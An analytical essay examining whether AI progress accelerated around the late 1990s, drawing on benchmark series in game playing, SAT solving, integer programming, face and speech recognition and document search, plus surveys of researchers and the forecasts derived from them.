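AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks that had learned which moves to consider and who was likely to win. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 the following March. According to a short history in the University of Alberta's *AlphaGo*, top professionals could until then beat the best programs even after giving them a three-stone handicap. Programs had been improving by about a stone a year, so they should have needed at least three more years to catch up. The president of the British Go Association called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength", and some people at DeepMind and elsewhere said experts had expected such a win to take another decade.

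Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, thought the jump was smaller than it looked, because AlphaGo had a much larger team (15 to 20 people) and much more computing power than any earlier Go program. Brundage found no rival that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. AlphaGo used 1,202 against Fan Hui, whereas programs at an event the previous November had run on two-core laptops, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

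In DeepMind's own tests, the same AlphaGo program ranged from about 2200 points on its smallest hardware to well over 3000 on its largest. If those points are comparable with the 84 a year that Thompson and colleagues found, the difference in hardware alone equalled nearly ten years of progress. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than the best existing programs.

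Those programs were also improving quickly. Facebook's darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months by using neural networks. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress had slowed since then, so AlphaGo was ahead of the trend of the preceding few years but close to the longer-term trend. Brundage estimated that it came perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule".

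That seems about right for playing strength, though the jump was probably much smaller for a given amount of computing. According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts had named hardware-adjusted Go ratings as a particularly important case to check, but Go is not among the completed cases in its main collection.

The comparison with chess supports the idea of thresholds. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. The threshold for beating champions was therefore much higher in Go than in chess, and machines reached it about twenty years later.

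### Are games typical of AI?

Moravec (1998) headed the chess chart in *Power and Presence* "a thin slice of AI". He argued that computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for publicity, so the computing power available for chess rose steadily while robotics and computer vision stayed at about 1 MIPS until 1990. If he was right, chess ratings would have risen steadily whether or not progress sped up in the rest of AI. Their steady rise is therefore strong evidence against a speed-up in chess but weak evidence against one elsewhere in AI.

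Games also suit computers unusually well, because the rules are exact, the result is unambiguous, and a faster machine can always search further. But exponentially growing computing power has brought steady gains in weather forecasting too, though forecasting of this kind isn't AI. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error of a three-day temperature forecast by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

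Fields also differ in how long machines take to pass through the range of human skill. According to summaries in AI Impacts' *All pages and blog posts*, machines took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman in draughts, and about twenty to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft. In sorting photographs into categories, they went from untrained to trained human level in three years. Steady improvement looks much more sudden in a field where the gap between ordinary and expert people is small.

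The production-planning problem that Martin Grötschel described allows one more comparison, because there are figures for 1988, 1997 and 2003. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* calculates that the speed of solving it doubled each year from 1988 to 1997 and grew 2.1-fold each year from 1997 to 2003. These rates appear to reflect only better algorithms, not faster computers. Grötschel probably chose the problem because the gains were large, but that would not explain why the rates before and after 1997 were so similar.

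## What do scores on fixed tests show?

Grötschel's production-planning example is a single problem. A fixed-test series, which records how successive systems score on the same or closely comparable tests over many years, is better evidence of how fast a field was improving. Few such series cover the years both before and after 1997. The best ones come from optimisation, logic, face recognition, speech recognition and document search, and they show different rates of improvement.

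### Integer programming

An integer program is the problem of finding the best plan that satisfies a list of constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on each route. Without the whole-number requirement, it is a linear program, which is much easier to solve.

Robert Bixby, a founder of the company behind the solver CPLEX, ran the versions released between 1991 and 2007 on the same computer, so faster hardware could not affect the result. The last version was about 29,000 times as fast as the first, which means speed grew by an average factor of 1.9 a year. The largest step came around 1998, when version 6.5 was nearly ten times as fast as its predecessor. Its developers had implemented a backlog of published theory that earlier versions did not use.

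The timing of the tenfold gain fits the strong claim very well, but the gain looks like a one-off jump. At the average pace of the other years, it would have taken four or five years, and it came from clearing a backlog, which developers can do only once. Progress on linear programs is harder to date. Bixby wrote in 2002 that better algorithms and faster machines had each made them about a thousand times faster to solve over roughly a decade, which gives only the average pace for that period.

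*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* also says that integer programming algorithms roughly doubled in speed each year, but warns that people noticed this field because of its gains. Across the areas it covers, the gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. The improvements were fairly smooth from year to year.

Thompson and Sherry's broader survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2022), covered 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers instead of starting from known successes. On problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the algorithm families studied had improved at least as fast as hardware. Most of these algorithms have little to do with AI, but the result suggests that integer programming is a favourable case.

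### Logical satisfiability

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or not B)" is satisfiable, because A can be true and B false. Adding "(A or not B) and (not A or B)" makes it unsatisfiable, since no choice meets all four conditions. Engineers use such formulas to check, for instance, whether a chip design can reach a faulty state. These formulas may have tens of thousands of variables, and each extra variable doubles the number of possible choices.

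In the early 1990s, the main method for settling such questions with certainty was DPLL, which dates from the early 1960s. A DPLL solver guesses the value of one variable, works out what follows, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and changes its last guess. It may run into the same contradiction many times because it keeps no record of the cause.

GRASP, a solver from 1996, works out which guesses caused each contradiction and adds a condition to the formula that rules out that combination. In 2001 the solver Chaff made this "clause learning" much faster in practice. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) calls the new approach a "breakthrough around the millennium" and reports that it solved some hardware-checking problems up to a hundred times as fast as any other.

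Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tried to separate the effects of methods and hardware by running old and new solvers on old and new computers. The old computer was a Pentium III from 1999 and the new one a server bought in 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved by three old solvers (GRASP, an early Chaff and one called siege) and three new ones:

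| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone added 27 solved problems and new methods alone added 41, but the two together added 138. About half of the total improvement therefore needed both, and no formula can divide that half fairly between them. New hardware probably also influenced the design of the new solvers. MapleSat19, the best solver on the 2019 computer, was the worst of the three new ones on the 1999 computer, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for modern machines.

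All three of the old solvers already used clause learning, so this comparison leaves out the gain from that breakthrough, but other results in the same experiment show it. On the 2019 computer, the older-style solvers satz (1998) and SATO (2000) solved 9 and 19 problems, while the early Chaff solved 71 and siege 93. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had also written solvers in both styles, which reduces the effect of differences in programming skill. His plain DPLL solver solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning solver solved 31 and 98. Hardware twenty years newer therefore roughly tripled the clause-learning solver's score without helping the plain DPLL solver. However, Knuth's DPLL solver solved 45 problems on the new computer when a separate program simplified each formula first.

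Some of these scores are unreliable. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, dismissed the experiment as "bogus" because it had counted wrong answers as solutions. On one unsatisfiable problem, both Chaff and GRASP had reported that a solution existed. Correcting the errors would lower the old solvers' scores and make the new methods look better. The errors might also explain why GRASP scored 73 on the old computer, more than its successors Chaff and siege, and scored only three higher on hardware two decades newer.

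Biere and colleagues ran 24 solvers, mostly competition winners from 1992 to 2022, on the same computers, using six sets of 100 to 400 problems from past competitions. Newer solvers generally solved more problems. The yearly gains were mostly small, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when developers began to simplify formulas before solving them, and another came after 2016.

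Researchers disagree about whether these later jumps matter. Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who wrote GRASP, have each said that SAT had seen no major breakthrough for close to two decades. Biere and colleagues disagree. They all take part in the SAT competitions or organise them, and they acknowledge that a finding of steady progress serves their interests. Their data are good evidence that progress continued, but not that it kept the pace of 1996 to 2001.

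SAT solving is probably the best example of a large gain in ability in the late 1990s, but there is too little earlier data to show whether the pace changed. The 1992 competition winner provides only one data point, and regular competitions began in 2002. That point is also hard to interpret, because the 1992 winner ranks last on the 2002 problems, as expected, but above the solver Chaff on those from 2020 and 2021. The later problems are so hard for both solvers that their ranking may depend on a few lucky successes.

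### Face recognition

A face recognition system in these tests compares two photographs and scores how similar they are. If the score is above a threshold, the system accepts them as the same person. It can wrongly accept photographs of two different people or wrongly reject two photographs of one person, and a stricter threshold makes the first error less common but the second more common. The testers therefore set the threshold so that the system wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs showing different people, then count how many pairs showing the same person it rejects.

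*FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2009) compiled such results from US government tests going back to 1993. The results for 1993 and 1997 come from one set of photographs, in which each person appears on different days. Those for 2002 and 2006 come from low-resolution visa photographs, which *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) used again.

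The table adds two measures of pace, the yearly fall in the error rate and the yearly growth in the odds of success. These odds are correct acceptances divided by false rejections, and chess ratings are based on the same scale.

| Year | False rejections per 100 | Yearly fall in errors since the last test | Yearly growth in odds since the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 79 | – | – |
| 1997 | 54 | 9% | 34% |
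| 2002 | 20 | 18% | 36% |
| 2006 | 2.6 | 40% | 75% |
| 2010 | 0.3 | 42% | 73% |

Both measures show much faster progress after 2002. They differ for the late 1990s, when errors fell twice as fast as before but the odds grew at almost the same rate. A third measure, percentage points per year, is a poor one here. It would show a slowdown after 2002 because only 20 points were left to remove.

Phillips and colleagues explain that the 79% came from researchers who later programmed an existing method and ran it on the newer test, although Jackson (2007), in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*, reports it as the score of an algorithm tested in 1993. The method also needed somebody to mark where the eyes were, whereas the 1997 system found the faces by itself. Progress before 1997 was therefore probably faster than the table suggests.

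Progress from 1997 to 2002 was probably slower than the table suggests, because the visa photographs were slightly easier. A simple reference algorithm rejected 87% of genuine pairs in the earlier set and 80% in the visa set, so its odds of success were 1.7 times as good on the visa photographs. If the best systems benefited equally, their odds would have grown by about 23% a year on equally hard photographs, instead of 36%. NIST, which ran the later tests, also reported substantial progress on indoor photographs between 2000 and 2002, so some of the gain may have come after the 1990s. After these corrections, there is no sign of a speed-up around 1997, at least on the odds scale.

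The speed-up after 2002 is much harder to dismiss, because the test photographs stayed the same. From 2002 to 2006, errors on them fell by a factor of 7.7, which Phillips and colleagues attribute to algorithms alone. On new high-resolution photographs with consistent lighting, the best systems wrongly rejected about 1% of genuine pairs. Errors had therefore fallen about twentyfold since 2002, with better photographs contributing a factor of about 2.6. Faster computers may also have helped the algorithms improve. NIST allowed each algorithm 72 hours of processor time to compare every pair in a set of 16,028 images, so designers could use methods that would have been too slow on older machines.

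Phillips and colleagues credit much of the progress to government evaluations and the large sets of photographs that came with them. One programme before the 2006 test had set a goal of cutting errors tenfold. Their explanation is plausible, although Phillips worked for NIST and helped to run these tests.

By 2006 the best algorithms had also reached roughly human level at matching unfamiliar faces under different lighting, a milestone much like Deep Blue's but without a famous opponent. Phillips and colleagues showed 26 students 80 moderately difficult pairs of faces. One algorithm did better than the students and two did about as well.

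Progress may have slowed after 2010. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 30% more accurate now than in 2010* reports that the four groups in both the 2010 and 2013 tests improved by 10% to 30%. If these figures are reductions in errors, errors fell by at most 11% a year, far below the earlier 42%. But systems in those tests had to find a face in a large database, which is a different task, and four groups are a small sample.

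Summaries of the whole period hide these changes of pace. Phillips, Grother and Micheals write in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (2011) that error rates for studio-like photographs fell by three orders of magnitude in twenty years. In the table, error rates fell by a factor of about 260, with most of the drop after 2002.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition has an unusually long record of government tests, but none of the available series runs through the late 1990s on the same material. NIST scored systems by their word error rate:

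E = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words a person said, S the number the system replaced with a wrong word, D the number it left out, and I the number it added. If someone says ten words and the system gets one wrong, misses one and adds one, the error rate is 30%.

The tests became harder as the systems improved. *Speech to Text*, a NIST chart covering 1988 to 2003, has separate lines for people reading aloud with vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words, and for spontaneous speech, broadcasts and telephone conversations. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) describes one such change, from a small-vocabulary task and spoken questions about air travel to a much larger collection based on the *Wall Street Journal*.

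In the mid-1990s researchers estimated that error rates in speech recognition were halving about every two years, or falling by 29% a year. In a 1995 pilot of the broadcast news tests, which used a radio programme about business, the best system had an error rate of 27%. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the lowest rates as 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998. The lowest rate therefore halved in three years, falling by about 21% a year.

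This progress was rapid, but slower than researchers had reported for the preceding years. More suitable training data may also explain a good deal of the early fall, since organisers began collecting a large set of broadcasts only after the pilot. Each year's test also used new recordings, so differences of two or three points between years are hard to interpret.

The 1998 results also suggest how much the systems gained from extra computing. The best system that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording had an error rate of 16.1%, almost the same as the best unrestricted system a year earlier. The time limit raised the error rate by 2.6 percentage points, about as much as a year of progress had lowered it.

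Telephone conversations were much harder to transcribe, because people in conversation interrupt themselves and speak less clearly than newsreaders. In the mid-1990s good systems got about 43% of the words wrong, compared with about 4% for people. NIST (2000) tested systems from five groups in March 2000, and the best got about 25% wrong. That is a large improvement in perhaps five years, but the tests used different conversations, and there is no comparable score from the 1980s.

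According to NIST's list of its speech tests, the broadcast news series ran from 1996 to 1999, and a new series, Rich Transcription, began in 2003. By 2006 the new series had shifted its focus to recordings of meetings, which were also the focus in 2007 and 2009. Speech recognition clearly improved in the late 1990s, but the record doesn't show that it improved faster than before, and the estimate from the mid-1990s suggests it may have improved slightly more slowly.

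### Document search

Document search is the clearest case of stagnation. In "ad hoc" retrieval, a system tries to rank the documents in a fixed collection by their relevance to a question it has not seen before. NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) supplies collections and questions, and people judge which documents are relevant.

TREC changed its questions from year to year, so a higher score could mean better systems or easier questions. To separate the two, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, compared the original entrants with a fixed set of systems. They ran five publicly available search systems, in seventeen configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005. If the field had been improving, the entrants should have beaten these fixed systems by more in the later years. The margin did not grow for either the typical entrant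 or the best ones.

The series is especially useful because it starts before the supposed speed-up and continues well after it. It shows no speed-up in the late 1990s and hardly any progress at all.

Yet researchers kept publishing improvements. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected results from papers at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments reported gains, many of them statistically significant. But researchers had usually compared their new method with a weak baseline, often one that scored below the median system in the original TREC test. Only a handful of experiments beat the best system from that test.

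Suppose that the best system in 1998 scored 0.30, and that five papers over the next decade each improved a simple system's score by 10%, from 0.22 to about 0.24. Each gain is real, but nobody has matched the 1998 score. A reader who assumes that the gains build on one another would wrongly infer a total improvement of 61%.

A companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, concluded that a decade of development had apparently not led to better systems. Lin (2018) called their verdict "damning" and complained that many researchers still chose convenient points of comparison. The plateau may have lasted longer. An article on weak progress in AI carried by SPE, a society for petroleum engineers, reports that a 2019 review of search algorithms put the field's high point in 2009.

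The flat scores are weak evidence that progress stalled, for two reasons. First, the task may have had little room for improvement, since BM25, a ranking formula from about 1994, seems to perform roughly as well as people do. Second, the collections do not include data on which results users click. A web search engine can learn from millions of clicks, so ordinary people's searches may have improved a great deal while scores on this test stood still.

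### The series compared

| Field | Years | Measure | Change around 1995–2000 | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 1991–2007 | Speed of successive solvers on one computer | Nearly tenfold jump around 1998 | Further gains, none as large |
| SAT | 1992–2022 | Problems solved within a time limit | Large jump from clause learning, 1996–2001 | Slow gains, with jumps around 2005 and after 2016 |
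| Face recognition | 1993–2010 | False rejections per 100 genuine pairs | Faster by one measure, steady by another | Much faster from 2002 to 2010 |
| Speech, broadcast news | 1995–1998 | Word error rate | Halved, from 27% to 13.5% | Test ended in 1999 |
| Speech, telephone | Mid-1990s to 2000 | Word error rate | Fell from about 43% to about 25% | NIST's later tests turned to meetings |
| Document search | 1994–2008 | Scores on TREC collections | No visible improvement | No visible improvement |

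Only integer programming and Boolean satisfiability (SAT) show a large jump around the late 1990s. Both involve searching for the solution to an exactly stated problem, and both improved mainly because developers found better ways to avoid pointless search. Neither benefited from abundant text, and the new methods did not obviously help with vision or speech recognition.

The results fit poorly with Moravec's view that faster computers ended a long period of stagnation in AI around 1990. If he was right, vision should have been among the first fields to speed up, but progress in face recognition did not clearly speed up until 2002. Speech recognition fits his view better, because error rates were already falling quickly in the early 1990s, but the shared tests began too late to show how fast they had fallen before.

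### How test records distort the pace

These records have biases of their own, which can hide a real change of pace or create a false one.

Organisers tend to start a test once systems are good enough to score something on it. The records therefore leave out the years when nothing worked, which can hide a speed-up within a single field. But many of these series began between 1987 and 1995, so the number of fields with measured progress rose steeply just before the supposed turning point. A chart of all the available series would therefore make progress in AI as a whole appear to speed up in the 1990s, even if the same abilities had been improving at the same rate for decades.

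Organisers also drop a test when systems have nearly solved it or when the sponsor wants something harder, so the results stop before progress on that test levels off. A chart that joins the steep part of one test's curve to the steep part of the next will make rapid progress look continuous and hide any slowdown in between. If the chart shows raw scores instead, each harder test will look like a setback. For example, the best error rate in NIST's speech tests went from 13.5% on broadcasts to 25% on telephone calls between 1998 and 2000, which could look like a decline although no system had become worse.

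A test that people keep using has a different problem because scores approach the maximum. On the 2019 computer in the SAT experiment by Fichte and colleagues, a solver from 2003 solved 93 of the 200 problems, one from 2008 solved 178 and one from 2019 solved 195. The 2008 solver left only 22 problems unsolved, so the small gain after 2008 doesn't show that progress almost stopped. Like expected scores in chess, such a test can show a false speed-up when results first rise from near zero and a false slowdown near the top. Using odds instead of percentages reduces both effects but doesn't measure how hard the last few problems are.

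If a test becomes easier, scores jump even without progress, and if it becomes harder, the scores can hide real progress. The best way to correct for this is to run one unchanged system on both versions, as in the comparisons of search engines and of photographs. The correction is imperfect because a change in the test can affect systems differently. Blurred pictures, for example, may lower a simple system's score much more than a better system's.

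Developers also learn to do well on the tests they know. Biere and colleagues point out that the SAT competition's 2022 winner was a descendant of the 2021 winner and had probably been tuned on the 2021 problems, where it beat its predecessor. Such tuning exaggerates the progress of recent systems, so it can make steady progress look like a recent speed-up. They partly addressed this by including problems from 2002, on which recent developers were unlikely to have tuned their solvers. In fields where shared tests first appeared around 1990, the same effect could create a false speed-up in the early 1990s, as researchers began to work towards a published score.

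Weak baselines distort the published record more than the tests themselves do. They make stagnation look like progress. If the number of papers doubles, the number of reported improvements may double too, even when the best system is no better than before. The problem extends beyond document search. The SPE article describes a comparison of 81 methods for "pruning" neural networks, or removing connections they do not need. Researchers had claimed that each method was an advance, but the comparison found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. In another study, six of seven neural systems for recommending films or products failed to beat simpler, older methods once the older methods were properly tuned.

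Finally, people choose which series to preserve and write about. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found gains of only 5% to 15% a year in recent SAT competitions, but much faster progress in retrospective surveys, where the problems were picked afterwards. Picking a field for its large total gain exaggerates the average pace but doesn't necessarily shift the date of any change. Picking one for a famous jump is worse because it also biases the apparent timing of progress. CPLEX 6.5 and clause learning are well documented partly because specialists regard them as turning points, so a search for breakthroughs around 1998 would probably find them, and would be less likely to find a field in which nothing happened that year.

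## Did researchers notice a speed-up in their own fields?

Few test series cover the years both before and after 1997, but some researchers worked throughout that period. Asking them whether their field sped up is a crude way to measure pace, because their answers depend on memory and on what each person counts as progress. However, it can be done even in fields that never had a shared test.

### Hanson's question

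Robin Hanson, who had questioned Moravec about researchers' computers, worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a specialist conference on probability in AI, where the other talks made him think about how far the subject had come. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years the subject had covered 5% to 10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. He had noticed no acceleration. He thought progress had arguably slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance.

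A few other people at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Until 2017, Hanson kept asking the question of experts he met at talks and private events. He asked them to judge their field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because people can define a field in hindsight around whatever succeeded.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts about 15 respondents. Four said that progress was getting faster, three that its pace was unchanged and two that it was slowing down. The other six did not answer this part, or Hanson may not have asked them. These are the nine answers about pace:

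| Respondent | Year | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several conference attendees | 2012 | Probability in AI | 5–10% | Same |
| Melanie Mitchell | 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Same |
| Murray Shanahan | 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | Same |
| Aaron Dollar | 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Timothy Meese | 2014 | Early visual processing | 5% | Slower |
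| Francesca Rossi | 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| David Kelley | 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years only |
| Henry Kautz | 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Jeff Legault | 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years only |

Four of the nine respondents (44%) reported acceleration, but this tally counts the conference attendees as one respondent. If there were three attendees and Hanson's own answer were also counted, the share would be four in twelve, or 33%.

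AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, an earlier summary, mentions only one report of acceleration in its introduction, from the slowest-moving field, but lists four in its table. The introduction was still accurate in July 2015, when Dollar's was the only such report. The other three came in over the following year, and AI Impacts apparently added them to the table without updating the introduction.

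None of the four placed the acceleration in the late 1990s. Dollar gave no date, and the other three put it between about 2011 and 2013. Kelley and Legault, whose twenty-year periods began in 1995 and 1996, also said there had been no earlier acceleration. This is the most direct testimony against a late-1990s speed-up, but it comes from only two people.

The answers from 2012 are less informative than they look. They cover 1992 to 2012. If progress sped up in 1990, as Moravec thought, all twenty years came after the change, and nobody should have noticed any acceleration. If the pace doubled in 1997, the first decade contained five slow years and five fast ones, so the second decade was only a third faster than the first. Even if the pace quadrupled in 1997, the second decade was 1.6 times as fast. Someone comparing two decades from memory could miss a difference of that size unless they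 remembered the change.

### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) put similar questions to a much larger group in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording of the questions. Respondents named the research area they had worked in longest and said how many years they had spent in it. They estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. Then they said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of those years.

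About two-thirds of the respondents (67%) thought their area had moved faster in the later half of their time in it, while 10% chose the earlier half. (A table in the same paper gives slightly different figures, 65% and 11%, with 24% seeing no difference.) This is strong agreement, but the median respondent had a career of only six years, and so was comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016.

In general, someone with T years in an area by 2016 compared the years before and after

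2016 − T/2

A respondent would need to have worked in the same area for 38 years, since 1978, to compare the years before and after 1997. Someone with twenty years' experience was comparing 1996–2006 with 2006–2016, and only eight of the 107 people whose estimates AI Impacts used had at least that much. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers thought progress had sped up in the early 2010s, but it cannot date any change to the late 1990s. That would have required a survey in 2000 of people with six years' experience.

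People who had been in the field longer were also less likely to respond. Respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents. The survey also covered only people who were still publishing in machine learning. If researchers tend to leave areas that have stalled, those who remain will report more acceleration than the whole original group would have. Hanson's respondents included specialists in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, two areas that nobody named in the 2016 survey.

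### Later surveys

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results of asking again in 2022 and 2023:

| Survey | Second half faster | First half faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

The questions hardly changed between surveys, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology, although the 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. Respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, so a typical respondent in 2023 was comparing the two and a half years before spring 2021 with the two and a half years after it.

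In each survey, most respondents placed the speed-up in the few years before they were asked. Progress may have kept accelerating, which is how Grace and colleagues interpret the answers. But respondents would also answer this way if they remembered recent advances better than older ones, and these surveys cannot separate the two explanations.

More recent studies mostly cover expectations about the future, which have no bearing on the 1990s. The interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) began with a question about how researchers expected AI to accelerate AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in 2018–2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among skilled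 general forecasters.

Even researchers' sense of their present speed may be unreliable. Staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is probably too high according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They may still be right that AI has made them faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from an outside assessment that Anthropic's progress has sped up greatly.

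### Turning the answers into forecasts

Hanson asked about pace because he wanted a forecast. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance to human level in T years and continues at the same average rate, then

years remaining = T/f − T

For 5% in twenty years, this gives 20/0.05 − 20 = 380 years. The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate:

| Pace of a field that covered 5% in the last 20 years | Years remaining |
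|---|---|
| Stays at the twenty-year average | 380 |
| Doubled five years ago and stays at the new rate | 238 |
| Doubles now and stays at the new rate | 190 |
| Doubles now and again every twenty years | 66 |

The second row resembles Legault's description of robotics, although he did not say how large the acceleration was. A forecaster who used only his 5% and ignored the acceleration would overestimate the remaining time by about 140 years.

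AI Impacts applied the formula to both surveys. It assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median field reached human level, and it counted the remaining years from 2020:

| Respondents | Median years remaining from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's group | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their area (8 people) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38 people) | 86 |
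| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69 people) | 24 |

The figure of 372 is simply what an answer of 5% in 2012 implies, since eight of the 380 years had passed by 2020.

Before the 2016 survey, Grace (2015) asked in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* why Hanson's method implied that human-level AI was centuries away, when researchers asked directly in other surveys expected it in thirty or forty years. Grace suggested that people may be too optimistic when they think about a project from the inside and more accurate when they extrapolate from past cases. Hanson may also have happened to meet people from slow fields, or his conversational style may have encouraged them to agree with him. Respondents might also regard steady exponential growth as "no acceleration", in which case a straight-line forecast would be based on a misreading of their answers.

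The 2016 survey suggests that the choice of respondents mattered more than the form of the question. Extrapolating the researchers' answers gave a median date of 2056, and so did asking them directly when machines would outperform people at every task. This close agreement was partly luck, because the median rose from 40 years to 90 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task.

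Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts in 2020 that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Applying the same filter to the 2016 survey raised the median from 36 years to 142, which gives him some support, although the higher figure is based on eight people. AI Impacts suggested two explanations for the difference: most of the progress may have been recent, so that experienced researchers were averaging it with slower decades, or newcomers may have overestimated the progress they had seen.

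Acceleration alone does not easily explain so large a gap. Someone with five years in an area must have answered about 15% to produce the newcomers' figure of 24 years, and someone with exactly twenty years must have answered about 12% to produce the veterans' figure of 142 years. If both were describing the same area, it would have progressed more in the last five years than in the whole twenty years that include them. The two groups must therefore have worked in different areas or judged the distance to human level differently.

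### Does the method give absurd results?

The strongest criticism of the long forecasts is that "the same rate" of progress assumes computing power will keep growing as fast as it did before. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson first asked his question. If that growth produced only 5% of the progress, continuing for 372 years means repeating it 18.6 times, which multiplies computing power by about 10^56.

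A more careful version of the calculation separates cheaper computers from higher spending. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold every 7.7 years and spending grows with the world economy at 3.5% a year, the computation available for a training run grows by a factor of about 10^53 over 372 years. Training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took about 10^23 operations, so the largest training run would then use about 10^76. That is far more than any plausible estimate of the computation evolution needed to produce human intelligence, so a method that implies such a requirement has probably gone wrong. The 142 years from the veterans in the 2016 survey imply about 10^43 operations, which is still enormous but less obviously absurd.

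If AI ability depends on inputs that grow exponentially, researchers could honestly answer 5% or 10% fairly late in the process. The most likely mistake is to assume that each percentage point takes equally long. For example, $1,000 growing by 10% a year takes about 48 years to reach $100,000, a tenth of a million. A straight-line forecast would put the million another 435 years away, but it takes only 24 more years.

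In his defence, Hanson argues that an outside view, based on how far fields have moved, is more reliable than experts' hopes. He also made his original forecast conditional on "current rates of progress". In later writing he has measured the remaining work in doublings of the world economy, about twenty in three centuries, and he expects AI to progress much faster if the economy does. This answers the complaint that he ignores changes in resources, but it commits him to the view that human-level AI needs resources on roughly the scale his critics find absurd.

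A defender of the method could instead argue that computing power isn't the bottleneck, and that progress might depend on insights that take a certain number of years however fast computers become. Hanson raised a similar possibility against Moravec. But he has also suggested that researchers find better algorithms largely because better hardware lets them explore more ideas, which makes this reply harder for him to use.

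### How the fields have fared

Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts. At a constant rate, a field that covered 5% from 1992 to 2012 should have covered another 3.5% by 2026.

Natural language processing has advanced much faster than the method predicted. In 2013 Claire Cardie estimated that the field had come 20% of the way in twenty years, and Peter Norvig agreed, adding that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable. At that rate the field would be about a third of the way by 2026. Yet language models now write essays, answer open-ended questions and produce working software. In April 2026 one of Anthropic's models made better decisions about AI research than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

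AI also improved at analogical reasoning much faster than Mitchell's 5% implied. Mitchell had studied analogy with letter puzzles, such as what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". In an informal trial in the early 2020s, a general language model from OpenAI solved nine out of ten such puzzles. The puzzles are a narrow test of analogy, but the model was not built to solve them.

The respondents may have remembered past progress accurately even though these forecasts failed. Progress in language could have been steady from 1992 to about 2011 and much faster afterwards, which is close to what Kautz reported in 2016. The mistake was to assume that the earlier pace would continue.

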